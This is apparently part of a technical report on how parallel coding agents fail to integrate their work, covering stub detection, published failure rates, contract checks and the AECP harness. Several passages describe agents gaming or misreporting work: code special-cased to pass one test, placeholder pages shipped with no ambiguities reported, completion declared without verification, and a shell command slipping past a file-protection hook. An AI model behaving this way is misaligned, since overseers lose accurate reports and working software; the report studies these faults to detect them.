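2. Empty each method that returns nothing. For the others, substitute a fixed return value: true and false in turn for a yes-or-no method, 0 and 1 for whole numbers, an empty text and "A" for text.
3. Run the tests on each altered version separately.
4. List the methods for which no altered version made a test fail.

*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) reports pseudo-tested methods in all 21 Java projects it examined. They made up 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%), with shares from 1% to 46% per project. One was in a library class that copies data to two outputs. Its test checked that the two outputs were equal, so it still passed when the copying was removed and both were empty.

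When the researchers went through 101 of these methods with developers, the developers considered only 30 worth extra testing. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) explains that extreme mutation testing creates far fewer altered versions of the code than ordinary mutation testing, which changes single instructions, but is worse at finding finer weaknesses in the tests.

Extreme mutation testing, which removes a method's behaviour and checks whether any test fails, can miss placeholders. It examines only code that the tests run, so it never flags a `charge` method that every test replaces with a mock. It also can't assess the tests for a stub, which has no behaviour to remove. Vera-Pérez and colleagues exclude empty methods and methods that return a fixed constant because developers do not usually write tests for them.

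The remaining gap is that the tool's substituted values may differ from the value a stub returns. Suppose the payments agent has finished `charge`, and the only test expects "paid" for a valid card. The tool from *Descartes* (2018) replaces the result with an empty string and then with "A". The test fails both times, so the tool counts `charge` as tested. But the same test would pass with the original stub, because the stub returns "paid".

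A team can close this gap by using the original stub from Git as the replacement. The integrator swaps it in for the finished component and runs all the tests. If none fails, the tests can't show whether the payments agent did its job. The integrator can also run the tests before the work starts, while the stub is in place, and ignore any that already pass when judging whether the component is finished. Feng and colleagues used a similar check for their benchmark, in which the tests for each new requirement had to fail on the previous version of a reference solution and pass on the next.

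The checks complement each other, as four possible faults in the web shop illustrate:

| Fault | Search for empty or constant functions | Mug purchase by credit card, checked at the bank | Replacing `charge` with the stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charge` only returns "paid" | Found | Found | No test fails, because nothing changes |
| `charge` checks the card number's length and returns "paid" | Missed | Found | Missed if a test uses a number that is too short |
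| `charge` works for credit cards but returns "paid" for every gift card | Missed | Missed | Missed if a test uses an expired credit card |
| `charge` works, but its tests would accept a stub | Missed | Missed | Found |

### Leftover stubs and code fitted to a test

Suppose the integrator adds the test with the expired card, and `payments/charge.py` later looks like this:

```
def charge(card, amount):
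    if card == EXPIRED_TEST_CARD:
        return "declined"
    return "paid"
```

This version passes every test in the first table except the one that checks the bank account. The payments agent may have written it early on as a better stub, so that the billing agent could try out a refused payment, or it may have written it after the new test failed, to make that test pass. The code is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

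Git's history and the agent's log also show whether the special case appeared before or after the failing test. A comment may mark the code as temporary, and the final report may list `charge` as unfinished. A reviewer can check all of this without judging what the agent intended. Similarly, Smyth and colleagues identify false reports by comparing an agent's final response with the record of its actions, and they leave intent out of the definition.

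The paper suggests that training may reward an agent for appearing to finish a task if the grader cannot tell that the work is unfinished, but it does not test whether this explains its results. A deadline in the harness can also leave a stub in place.

An ordinary leftover placeholder needs an owner to finish it. If the agent fitted the code to a test, the test needs work as well, because it accepted a function that recognises only one card number. Adding a second expired card to the test, with a number the payments agent has not seen, would make that function fail.

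## How often parallel agents fail to integrate

The cases so far show that parallel agents can fail in all four ways, but not how often. Published failure rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on what the researchers counted. The broadest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who ran three coding agents on the same tasks with and without subagents.

### The same tasks with and without subagents

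Of the 354 tasks, 100 were bug fixes in existing projects, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The others needed more code. The agent translated Python or C code into another language in 150 tasks (RepoZero), built a library from a written description in 26 (NL2Repo), and rebuilt a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy in 50 (ProgramBench). The last 28 tasks came from LoopsBench. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each agent attempted each task once with subagents and once without, under the same time limit, for a total of 2,124 runs.

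The table gives the percentage of tasks fully solved, first with subagents and then without:

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

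Of all 354 tasks, Codex solved 154 with subagents and 146 without. Claude Code solved 122 with subagents and 164 without, and Kimi Code solved 136 with and 155 without. The declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code are statistically significant, but Codex's small gain is not.

Subagents did better on larger tasks. Averaged over the three agents, the share of tests passed was 8.3 points lower with subagents on RepoZero, about the same on NL2Repo, 1.2 points higher on ProgramBench and 4.3 points higher on LoopsBench. These benchmarks are listed by the average amount of code a task needs, from least to most.

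Using subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the agent. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with subagents and 7.7 million without. The average run also took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

Each task was run only once per mode, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Claude Code's threefold improvement on LoopsBench, for example, is a rise from two solved tasks to six. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 percentage points on average.

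The time limit may matter too. Claude Code passed 0.5% of ProgramBench tests with subagents and 1.8% without, in runs averaging 39 minutes. When Lyu and colleagues gave it up to four hours and a newer model, Opus 5.5, it passed 95.5% and 90.7% on ten tasks from the same benchmark. The model and the limit both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But near-zero scores in such short runs are weak evidence of whether the parts would have fitted together.

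Subagents helped when the main agent used what they sent back. On one NL2Repo task, eight Kimi Code subagents handled delivery files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm, and the run took 468 seconds instead of 734. On a LoopsBench security exercise, a subagent found a mathematical requirement that the main agent then built into its solution. That solution passed every check, while the version produced without subagents failed.

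### Failure patterns in 650 runs

Annotators read all 1,062 runs with subagents and found coordination failures in 650 of them (61%), with 804 instances of 28 patterns. They compared each run with the same agent's run without subagents. Two people labelled each run independently, and their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The 61% can include runs that produced a working program, so it is not a share of failed tasks. On one RepoZero task, Claude Code finished and checked its program, then waited for a subagent it no longer needed, and the deadline ended the run. The program passed all 39 tests, but the run still counts among the 650.

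Three patterns make up half of the 804 instances. In 154 cases, the main agent started so many subagents that they used up the budget. In 128, a subagent stopped before finishing its work, and in 120, one agent overwrote a file due for delivery.

The mix of problems depends on the harness. Clashes over files account for 62.9% of Codex's instances. This fits Codex's design, in which the main agent keeps editing while subagents work. For Claude Code, 39.8% of instances involve badly balanced work, mostly too many subagents.

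### Silent and visible patterns

Li and colleagues separate patterns that break a coordination requirement from patterns that only waste effort, but they do not say which ones a user would notice. The sorting in the following table is this report's interpretation of their descriptions, and several patterns could go in either group.

| Pattern | Instances | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent overwrites a deliverable | 120 | Can be silent |
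| Other clashes over files | 93 | Can be silent |
| Agents disturb a shared environment | 54 | Can be silent |
| A subagent gets incomplete requirements | 23 | Can be silent |
| The main agent declares the work complete without verifying the whole | 18 | Can be silent |
| A checking agent's result never arrives | 17 | Can be silent |
| No agent has the job of writing a required component | 14 | Can be silent |
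| Agents build related parts without a contract | 5 | Can be silent |
| Other gaps in assembly, handover or final checks | 19 | Can be silent |
| Too many subagents exhaust the budget | 154 | Usually visible |
| A subagent's work ends early | 128 | Usually visible |
| Nobody takes over a failed subagent's work | 42 | Usually visible |
| Investigation holds up the implementation | 40 | Usually visible |
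| A retry starts again without earlier findings | 25 | Usually visible |
| Other delays and overloads | 52 | Usually visible |

By this sorting, 363 instances (45%) could produce a wrong program without raising an error. A narrower count, limited to overwritten deliverables, components without an owner, unverified completion and missing contracts, gives 157 (20%). Both figures are upper limits on silent failures, because they include faults that somebody noticed.

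In one run, a Codex subagent replaced the main file of a finished Rust program with a version that had a different module layout. The main agent noticed the change and reconciled the two versions, and the result passed its test. In another run, Kimi Code divided a library called `verifiers` among five subagents but assigned its core module to none of them. One subagent reported that the missing classes made a full test impossible. The package then failed every official test, and its first user would almost certainly have noticed the failure.

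Two other cases were closer to silent failures. In the first, two of Claude Code's subagents used the same folder, `/tmp/t1`, for their test data. After one had filled it, the other deleted and recreated it, and the first went on testing with the wrong files. In the second, Kimi Code compared a translated program's normal output and exit codes with the original's, then declared the task complete without checking the error output, although it had itself simplified some error messages.

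Most of the file clashes are not semantic conflicts in the Git merge sense. In the overwriting case, the agents worked in one shared folder, where the last version written replaces the earlier one. If the agents had used separate worktrees, Git would have reported many such clashes as textual conflicts.

A visible failure can also leave a silent one behind. In the seqtk run, five of the 18 subagents that the deadline cut off had already written source files for their commands without reporting that they were done. Nothing in the successful build would tell a user which of those five files were finished. (The program's score of 92 out of 440 tests, or 21%, was still well above Kimi Code's average of 1.7% on ProgramBench with subagents.)

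### Swarms that merge by staying apart

Larger groups also struggle to get their work merged at all. In the fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic let swarms of 10 to 80 agents work for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. It made little difference whether the instructions told the agents to form teams, specified the teams, or made one agent the CEO.

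The share of pull requests merged by the end fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the swarms of 80, agents running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs. To see how, Anthropic also measured how much code the agents shared. If p is the fraction of a file that an agent wrote, the agent's score is

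Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p,

summed over all files. An agent that works only in its own files scores 0. One that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2 ≈ 0.13. An agent that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent had very high ownership of its files. These agents avoided conflicts mostly by working on separate code. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge share with relatively high code sharing.

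A system can therefore have a high merge rate and still contain many silent failures. The web shop's agents would have a merge rate of 100% and a sharing score of 0, since each wrote in its own folder, and the customer would still pay €1,999 for a mug. Working in separate files prevents textual conflicts but not mismatches at the interfaces between those files.

The finished games were all poor, with inscrutable interfaces and steep learning curves. Anthropic attributes this to the models' weak taste in game design and reports no count of integration faults, so the games' quality doesn't show how well their parts fit together.

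### Runs with little to integrate

Some parallel runs have no separately written code to combine. Lyu and colleagues let Codex use subagents on randomly drawn tasks and found that the share of tests passed rose by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the subagents wrote no code in 29 of 30 runs and mostly checked the main agent's program. Counting such runs as successful parallel development would make integration failures look rarer than they are.

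When the researchers told the main agent to give each subagent its own module, faults appeared where the modules met. When the agents rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. The debugging and coroutine libraries needed access to the core's call stack, the record of which functions are running. No agent provided that access, and none wrote the debugging library. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests needed access to the call stack.

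In another run, one subagent called a second subagent's module with an argument the module didn't accept. Thirty-four tests failed until a third subagent fixed the module 80 minutes later. A study that looked only at the finished program would have missed this fault.

Teams' programs also fail for reasons other than combining the agents' work. Many breaks, which the researchers call coupling breaks, came from an edit to code that every input passes through, such as a new error check that rejects valid input. The researchers found 15 coupling breaks in runs with subagents and 15 in runs without. Six of the 15 with subagents involved code that a subagent had written. Those six accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that the teams' programs once passed and then permanently stopped passing.

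Coupling breaks were often silent while the agents were working. In 14 of the 15 coupling breaks in team runs, the agent ran its own tests after the edit, but none of those tests used an input that the edit now rejected. For example, on a rebuilt compiler, the main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, so none triggered the new check.

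### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure such different things that averaging them would be meaningless:

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Runs with at least one coordination failure, repaired or not | 650 of 1,062 |
| Mediratta and colleagues | Failures of two unaware Opus 4.8 agents on tasks with a shared interface | 43% |
| Xia and colleagues, reviewed pull requests | Runs with a test that fails only on the combination | 1 of 834 |
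| Xia and colleagues, constructed tasks | The same | 105 of 108 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Runs in which the main agent's edit to a subagent's module broke at least five tests | 7 of 70 |

The same result can count as a success or a failure depending only on the threshold. Chacón Sartori counts a class as successful if it passes 80% of its tests, whereas Mediratta and colleagues require both tasks to pass completely. The student-grades class that passed 30 of 31 tests meets the 80% threshold but would fail under Mediratta and colleagues' rule.

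The failure rate also depends on when researchers count failures. Suppose agents merge 100 pairs of components, and 20 pairs have a mismatch. The integrator finds 12 of them in the first test run, a reviewer finds five more, and three reach users. The failure rate is 20% at the merge, 8% after the test run, and 3% after the review. Xia and colleagues took their mined pairs from pull requests that people had already reviewed, so those pairs resemble the ones in the example after review. Li and colleagues counted faults from the merge onward, including those that the main agent later fixed.

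Some benchmark scores include some repair of the agents' work. Mediratta and colleagues merged each pair of changes in three ways, one of which used a model to resolve conflicts, and counted the pair as a success if any of the three results worked. When the two tasks required incompatible edits to the same code, the conflict-resolving model raised the success rate of unaware agents running on open-weight models from 9% to 19%.

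Those tasks also show why a high failure rate doesn't have to mean many silent failures. Success with Opus 4.8 fell from 62% for one agent to 16% for two, a much bigger drop than on tasks with a shared interface. In 58% of the failures, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases. Tasks with a shared interface failed less often, but their failures more often followed a clean merge.

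The choice of tasks also raises the rates. The researchers kept a shared-interface task only if neither half could pass the integration test alone. They describe the benchmark as diagnostic and say it does not predict how often such conflicts arise in practice.

Every rate also depends on the tests. If no test checks the amount the bank receives, a shop that charges 20 cents for a mug counts as a success. Faulty grading can also make results look worse than they are. On one ProgramBench task, the official script was set to stop at the first failing test, so most tests never ran. After Lyu and colleagues removed that setting, a single agent's score rose from 57.5% to 92.2% with no change to its program.

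A comparison between one agent and several can be out of date within a few model releases. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The gain shrank as single agents began to check their own work for longer. These results do not show that newer models make fewer integration errors. In the swarms, newer models also differed in how much they merged and how much code they shared.

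### Five missing contracts and a fifth of the tokens

The findings differ most on contracts. Only five of the 804 instances that Li and colleagues identified were missing contracts, whereas *AECP* attributes 22.2% of its baseline team's tokens to rework at module boundaries.

Both can be right. In the five cases, agents built related parts without agreeing on how they would interact. In one, a Kimi Code subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, and the main agent reconciled the function and the tests. This counts as one case, regardless of how many tokens the repair took.

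*AECP* used a language model to label every step of the agents' work, counting a step as rework if an agent revised existing code because decisions in different modules were incompatible. A team with a contract can still do a lot of this rework, for example if an agent departs from the contract. The tasks also differed. All 104 tasks in *AECP* required a team to build a library, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6. In the study by Li and colleagues, only 26 tasks came from that benchmark, and 100 were bug fixes, which have few boundaries between modules where agents could make mistakes.

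Neither number measures silent failures. Agents do rework only after somebody has found a mismatch, so the 22.2% covers only the tokens used to repair known mismatches.

### What a true rate would require

Xia and colleagues call for records of parallel work that has not been reviewed or repaired. Those records would have to preserve the shared starting commit, each agent's separate patch and the intermediate states. The work would have to come from ordinary projects, without selecting tasks that are likely to clash.

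Researchers could then test the patches as in STALE and run the same tests on the version the integrator delivered, to see how many faults the integrator removed. The tests would also have to cover what users do, and someone other than the agents that wrote the code would have to supply the expected results. Later bug reports and corrections would reveal faults that the tests missed, such as a payment that never reached the bank.

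The failure rate is also more useful when measured against only those merges in which one agent's component uses another's, or in which both have to follow the same rule. Dividing by all merges would include many unrelated changes.

A study would need a large sample. If 1% of such merges contained a silent failure, and the failures were independent, it would need about 300 merges for a 95% chance of seeing even one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Comparing two ways of coordinating agents would take many more. The study would also have to test more than pairs of changes because, as Xia and colleagues point out, some failures may appear only when three or more changes are combined.

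## Checking code against the contract

Each agent in the web shop reads the contract and writes code that it takes to match. A program can do part of that comparison, once somebody has put the contract into a form the program can process. Take one clause:

```
get_price(item)        returns a number of cents
```

The mug costs €19.99, so the correct result is 1999 cents. A useful check should detect the earlier fault, in which the catalogue agent switched from cents to euros, billing kept dividing by 100, and the customer paid €0.20.

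### Types and schemas

A type declaration covers the word "number" and leaves out "cents":

```
def get_price(item: str) -> int:
```

If the catalogue agent returns a decimal price but leaves the declared return type as `int`, a type checker can report the mismatch. If the agent also changes `int` to `float`, the checker finds no mismatch in the catalogue, and it accepts billing's `get_price(item) / 100` with either type.

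Giving each unit its own type works better. In Python, a programmer can define `Cents` and `Euros` as separate types, although both are ordinary numbers underneath, and write one function that converts between them:

```
def to_euros(price: Cents) -> Euros:
```

If billing calls `to_euros(get_price(item))` and the catalogue starts to return `Euros`, the checker reports an error in billing after the merge. But if billing converts the price itself with `Euros(get_price(item) / 100)`, the checker accepts the line both before and after the change, because dividing either type gives a plain number.

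Programs that exchange data over a network often use a schema, which describes the fields in a message and their types. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product-search service whose schema declares the price only as a decimal number. The sample price is 10.99, but the schema would also accept 1099. If a schema for the web shop required a whole number, it would reject 19.99 for the mug but accept 20 for a poster that costs exactly €20.

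### Preconditions and postconditions

Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" can also express the unit. His *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) explains the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client has to hand over a package of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier has to deliver it within four hours. In code, a precondition is what the caller must ensure, and a postcondition is what the function guarantees in return. The program can check both at runtime and stop with an error if either is false.

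Suppose `price_list` holds the supplier's prices in euros:

```
def get_price(item):
    assert item in price_list                         # precondition
    result = ...
    assert result == round(100 * price_list[item])    # postcondition
    return result
```

This postcondition rejects both 19.99 for the mug and 20 for the poster.

An integrator can also use a failed condition to decide which workstream has to make the repair. According to Meyer, a false precondition means a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition means a bug in the function. Meyer also wants only one side to be responsible for each condition, so either the caller guarantees it or the function handles the exception. Without such a rule, the billing and payments agents might both check whether a card has expired, or each might leave it to the other.

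An invariant is a condition that must hold after every public operation on an object. The price cache in the STALE benchmark could have the invariant that every cached price equals the price in the database. If agent B's bulk update belonged to the same class, the first update of a cached price would violate the invariant and raise an error. Like any run-time check, this works only if someone runs the merged code.

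Meyer's rule for replacing a function in a subclass is also a precise test for whether a contract change is safe. The replacement may demand less of its callers or promise them more, but not the reverse. With ⇒ for "guarantees", this means

old precondition ⇒ new precondition, and new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition.

"The result is the price in euros" does not guarantee "the result is the price in cents", so the switch fails the test.

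However, the test catches only errors that the conditions rule out. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) distinguishes full postconditions, which capture everything a function should do, from partial ones, such as requiring only that a sorting function's output be as long as its input. For `get_price`, a partial postcondition might be `result >= 0`, which both 1999 and 19.99 satisfy. Language models tend to write simple, incomplete postconditions that constrain only the output, according to *Beyond Postconditions* (2025). An agent that adds conditions to its own code may therefore leave out the unit again.

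Two further weaknesses are unrelated to models. Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, checks only preconditions by default, so the postcondition of `get_price` would have no effect. The catalogue agent also owns that postcondition, so if it deliberately switches to euros, it can delete `100 *` in the same commit.

### Tests that the consumer writes

The catalogue agent cannot change one of billing's conditions unnoticed. Robinson proposes that each consumer of a service write tests for what it needs, and that the service's developers run them. In the product-search example, the service reports whether each product is in stock, which requires a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. Neither consumer uses this information. Their tests would show that the service can drop the stock field but must keep the price.

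Pact is a testing tool that automates this for programs that communicate through web requests or message queues. If the catalogue were a web service, it would work like this:

1. Billing's test gives Pact a request (the price of the mug) and the part of the response that billing needs (1999).
2. Billing's real code sends the request to a mock catalogue that Pact provides. The mock checks the request and returns 1999.
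3. The test confirms that billing handles the response correctly.
4. Pact saves the request and the response in a file.
5. Pact sends the saved request to the real catalogue and compares its response with the saved one.

In the euro example, billing's mock kept returning 1999, and nobody compared it with the real catalogue. Step 5 makes that comparison, and the billing agent's outdated expectation of 1999 helps expose the change. If both components are part of one program, the integrator can run billing's test directly on the merged catalogue without Pact.

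Whether the test fails depends on how strictly billing compares the response. Pact's *Matching* recommends being as loose as possible with responses and usually checking only the types of values. Exact values make tests fragile, since editing the test data can break them. But a type match on 1999 accepts any whole number:

| Form of the clause | 19.99 for the mug | 20 for a €20 poster |
|---|---|---|
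| Schema: a whole number | Rejects | Accepts |
| Partial postcondition: at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Full postcondition: 100 times the list price | Rejects | Rejects |
| Consumer test: a whole number | Rejects | Accepts |
| Consumer test: the exact number of cents | Rejects | Rejects |

Pact can set up known data before it sends the request. If the test fixes the mug's price at €19.99, billing can safely require exactly 1999.

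Consumer tests are better at checking what a consumer receives than what it sends. In the first web shop example, the contract left the unit of `charge` open, and billing sent 1999 and expected "ok". If the integrator sends the same request to the real payments component, the component charges €1,999 and returns "ok", so the test passes. Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* explains that contract tests leave side effects to the producer's own tests.

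Tests can also be too strict. In one of Pact's examples, a consumer's test requires a service to reject usernames of 21 characters. If the service later allows 50, the test fails although the change harms nobody. Robinson adds that consumer tests protect consumers only as far as the tests are valid and complete. Robinson also points out that "a breaking change is still a breaking change", so somebody still has to adapt billing to it.

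### A harness that manages the contract

Agents can forget to write such tests, run them or tell others about a change. The harness does some of these jobs in *AECP* (Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol), a 2026 paper by Jiaqi Xue and colleagues, mostly at AWS AI Labs. Agents must communicate through structured records instead of free-form messages, and the harness stores and acts on these records.

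A leader agent first divides the project into modules, lists their public functions and dependencies, and assigns each module to one worker. In the web shop, the rest would go as follows:

1. The catalogue agent submits a contract record for its module, with the name of `get_price`, its parameters and what it returns.
2. The harness generates a stub in the file where the finished function will go, so billing can import it at once and never has to change the import. Calling the stub raises an error, unlike the earlier `charge` stub that returned "paid".
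3. Billing registers with the harness as a consumer of `get_price`.
4. The catalogue agent submits its finished code. The harness compares the code with the latest record and rejects it if it finds a definite mismatch. The agent then has to repair the code or revise the record.
5. If the agent revises the record, the harness notifies every consumer registered for a changed or removed function and marks it stale.
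6. A stale agent cannot complete its task until it has read the current record and registered again.

The harness applies these rules only when an agent uses one of its tools, for example to submit code. It does not monitor the files between tool calls.

A second kind of record holds findings that do not belong in an interface. In the paper's example, one worker notes that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, and the harness shows the note to another worker when it opens that function. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the NL2Repo benchmark, the harness delivered an average of 41.9 notes per task, and a model given the logs classified 36% of them as used by the recipients.

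### What the syntax check compares

For step 4, the harness parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its functions, classes and statements. It does not run the code or consult a language model, whereas Lin and colleagues use an agent for this review. It checks whether:

- every function or class in the record exists;
- the parameters match;
- the declared types agree, where the code declares any;
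- a directly written return value contradicts the promised type or field names;
- a shared class has the attributes in the record;
- any generated stub remains.

In one example, the record specifies a parser with an attribute called `errors`, but the code sets only `_problems`. The harness rejects the code and reports the missing attribute.

Each comparison can pass, fail or abstain. One failure rejects the code, while abstentions have no effect. A comparison abstains when the code lacks type declarations, a function accepts arbitrary arguments, or another function produces the return value. Abstaining avoids false alarms, but it also means that code can pass when most comparisons abstained.

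Comparing each agent's code with a record of the agreement also shows which agent departed from it. The conflict detector in *The Specification Gap* could not show this because it compared two agents' code with each other.

Some of the gaps can let silent failures through. The check ignores parameters' default values, so it would accept a change like the one to scikit-learn's default setting. It detects only stubs that raise the generated error, so a handwritten stub such as `return "paid"` passes as finished code.

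### Scores and token costs

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on 172 tasks from three benchmarks, in which agents build a Python project from a written description. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Every team had three workers. The scores are average shares of hidden tests passed:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.471 |
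| Team with free-form messages | about 0.41 |
| Team in separate worktrees, with a manager that merges | about 0.48 |
| AECP | 0.521 |

The paper gives the middle two scores only relative to AECP, which scored 28.2% higher than the team with free-form messages and 8.5% higher than the team in worktrees. AECP was also faster than both teams, but used 46% more tokens than a single agent.

The 28.2% figure is high largely because the messaging team did badly, scoring below a single agent. AECP's advantage over one agent was five percentage points on average and smaller with the strongest model. With Opus 4.8, AECP scored 0.68 on NL2Repo against 0.65 for one agent, and 0.70 on Doc2Repo against 0.71. On the easiest NL2Repo tasks, a single agent running Opus 4.6 scored highest and used the least time and the fewest tokens.

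Repeated work accounts for part of a team's token use. When Opus 4.6 agents coordinated through messages on NL2Repo, they used 26.8% of their tokens rediscovering what another agent had already found, in addition to the 22.2% they used for rework at module boundaries. The researchers checked 50 flagged events by hand and confirmed all of them, which supports the language model's labels but does not show how many cases it missed.

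The researchers measured AECP's token savings in two steps, starting from the team in worktrees. Giving the workers a common workspace and shared findings cut token use by 25.5%, and adding contracts cut the remaining use by 13.2%. They don't report a similar breakdown for scores, so the contracts' contribution to the score of 0.521 is unknown.

With Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, the harness reported a contract violation in at least one submission in 54% of tasks, and a revision triggered a notice to dependent workers in 62%. It rejected 16% of all submissions. These figures do not show how many silent failures AECP prevented, because many of the mismatches that the check can detect, such as a missing function or a wrong parameter name, would have stopped the program with an error once the call ran. Finding them early still saves time because dependent workers have built less on top of them.

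### A written rule and a hook that crashed

Instructing agents to follow the contract can fail when no checks enforce it, as in a case described in *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026). Fawcett's tool extracts contracts from an existing application, and a fresh agent rebuilds the application from them. For a small personal website, the agent received contracts for eight pages but tests for only two. A written rule told it to pick one failing test at a time, so it had no reason to build the other six pages.

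The stronger model, Claude Sonnet, built the two tested pages and flagged the other six. The weaker model, Claude Haiku, built placeholders for all eight and reported no ambiguities. Both passed the tests. Fawcett concluded that the weaker model met the requirements the tests checked but broke a written rule they didn't cover.

Fawcett then added a hook, a script that the harness runs before an agent's action and that can block it, to stop agents from writing pages without tests. In a later correction, Fawcett withdrew the claim that the hook had worked and reported that it had crashed on every call. The harness treated the crash as a harmless error and let the agent continue, so no released version of the tool enforced the rule until Fawcett repaired the hook in September 2026. A different hook, which Fawcett used only for evaluation, did run. When Fawcett told agents to write to protected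 files, this hook blocked both attempts that used the editing tools but neither of the two that used a shell command.

A contract check can fail silently, just like the code it checks. To guard against this, a team can submit code that deliberately breaks the contract and confirm that the harness rejects it. Fawcett later made one of the tool's hooks update a small file each time it ran, so a missing file would show that the hook had never started.

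The comparison between Sonnet and Haiku covers one small website, and Fawcett could not establish how many runs each model had. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) has a larger sample but covers open-source projects' rules on AI contributions, not interfaces. Agents opened the rules file in 3.5% of the 347 runs that did not prompt them to. Every agent complied when told directly to run a verification or disclose the use of AI. They were much worse at following rules that required them to hold back or undo work, and stronger models did no better. Fawcett's rule about untested pages also required restraint, but the stronger model in that comparison followed it.

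Written instructions can influence what agents do. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools named in a project's instruction file far more often than other tools. In one of Muku's experiments, five agents had instructions to leave a shared file to its owner, and all of them did. But an integrator who relies on instructions alone cannot tell which agents followed them.

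### The switch to euros passes the check

Suppose the web shop uses AECP, and the contract record gives the return type of `get_price` as a decimal number. The catalogue agent switches from cents to euros and submits its code. The function's name, parameters and return type still match the record, so the harness accepts the code. The record has not changed, so the harness marks no agent as stale. Billing still divides by 100, and the customer pays €0.20.

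AECP's example record has fields for names, types and structure but none for units. The leader's instructions also require descriptions of data shared between modules to contain names, "never concrete values or expected outputs". This rule prevents the leader from turning a guess into a binding requirement, but it also rules out an example such as "the mug gives 1999", which would have settled the unit.

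A team can work around this by putting the unit in the function's name or return type, which the harness does compare. If the function is called `get_price_cents` or its return type is `Cents`, an agent that switches to euros has a reason to change that name, and the harness notifies billing when it does. But the harness cannot check that the function actually returns cents, so if an agent changes the calculation and keeps the name, the check still passes.

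### Enforcing a wrong contract

A check compares code with the contract, so if the contract is wrong, correct code fails. Suppose the contract lists `charge(card, amount)`, but the payments agent finds that the bank also requires a reference number. The agent writes `charge(card, amount, reference)`, and the check rejects it.

The agent can now revise the record, in which case the harness notifies billing. It can also go back to two parameters and send the bank the same invented reference with every payment, which passes the check. If the bank treats the later payments as duplicates of the first, the shop will ship goods it never gets paid for.

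An incomplete contract also lets faults through. In one of Fawcett's experiments, an agent rebuilt a small application from its contract and got the field names and date format right. But where the original rejected a request with a missing field, the rebuilt version stored a half-empty record. The contract didn't cover missing fields, and the generated test accepted any response code below 500. The original and rebuilt versions of a to-do application both returned a field called `status`, but it held a number in one and a word in the other.

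Extracting a contract from existing code can also turn a bug into a requirement. Fawcett's tool treats a behaviour as intended only if its sources agree and there is evidence that somebody chose it, such as a comment in the code. Otherwise it prompts a person to decide. The same caution makes sense when parallel agents agree, because agents running the same model can share a misreading.

### Rereading without adapting

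Now suppose the catalogue agent does revise the record, changing the return type from a whole number to a decimal. The harness marks billing stale. The billing agent reads the new record, registers again and completes its task, but the line that divides by 100 may still be there. Xue and colleagues state that the worker remains responsible for adapting the code. The harness tracks whether the agent has read the new record, but it compares each module only with that module's own record, so it does not check billing's calls to the catalogue.

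The register also misses some of the agents a change affects. An agent that forgets to register isn't notified. Shipping and the sales report use billing's total, so they are registered for that function and not for `get_price`. A change to `get_price` leaves the record for billing's total unchanged, so the harness never marks them stale. The harness could follow dependencies further, but then a change to `get_price` would stop work on most of the shop, even though only billing and the product page might need new code.

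A stricter rule would require a stale agent to pass its own consumer test against the new catalogue before finishing. Billing's test would fail at first, because it expects 1999 and receives 19.99. If the agent only updated the expected price, the test would fail again when billing passed about 0.20 to `charge` instead of 19.99. The agent would then have to remove the division. The rule would catch this error only if the test checked the amount billing passes to `charge` as well as the price it receives.

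## Testing and reviewing the merged system

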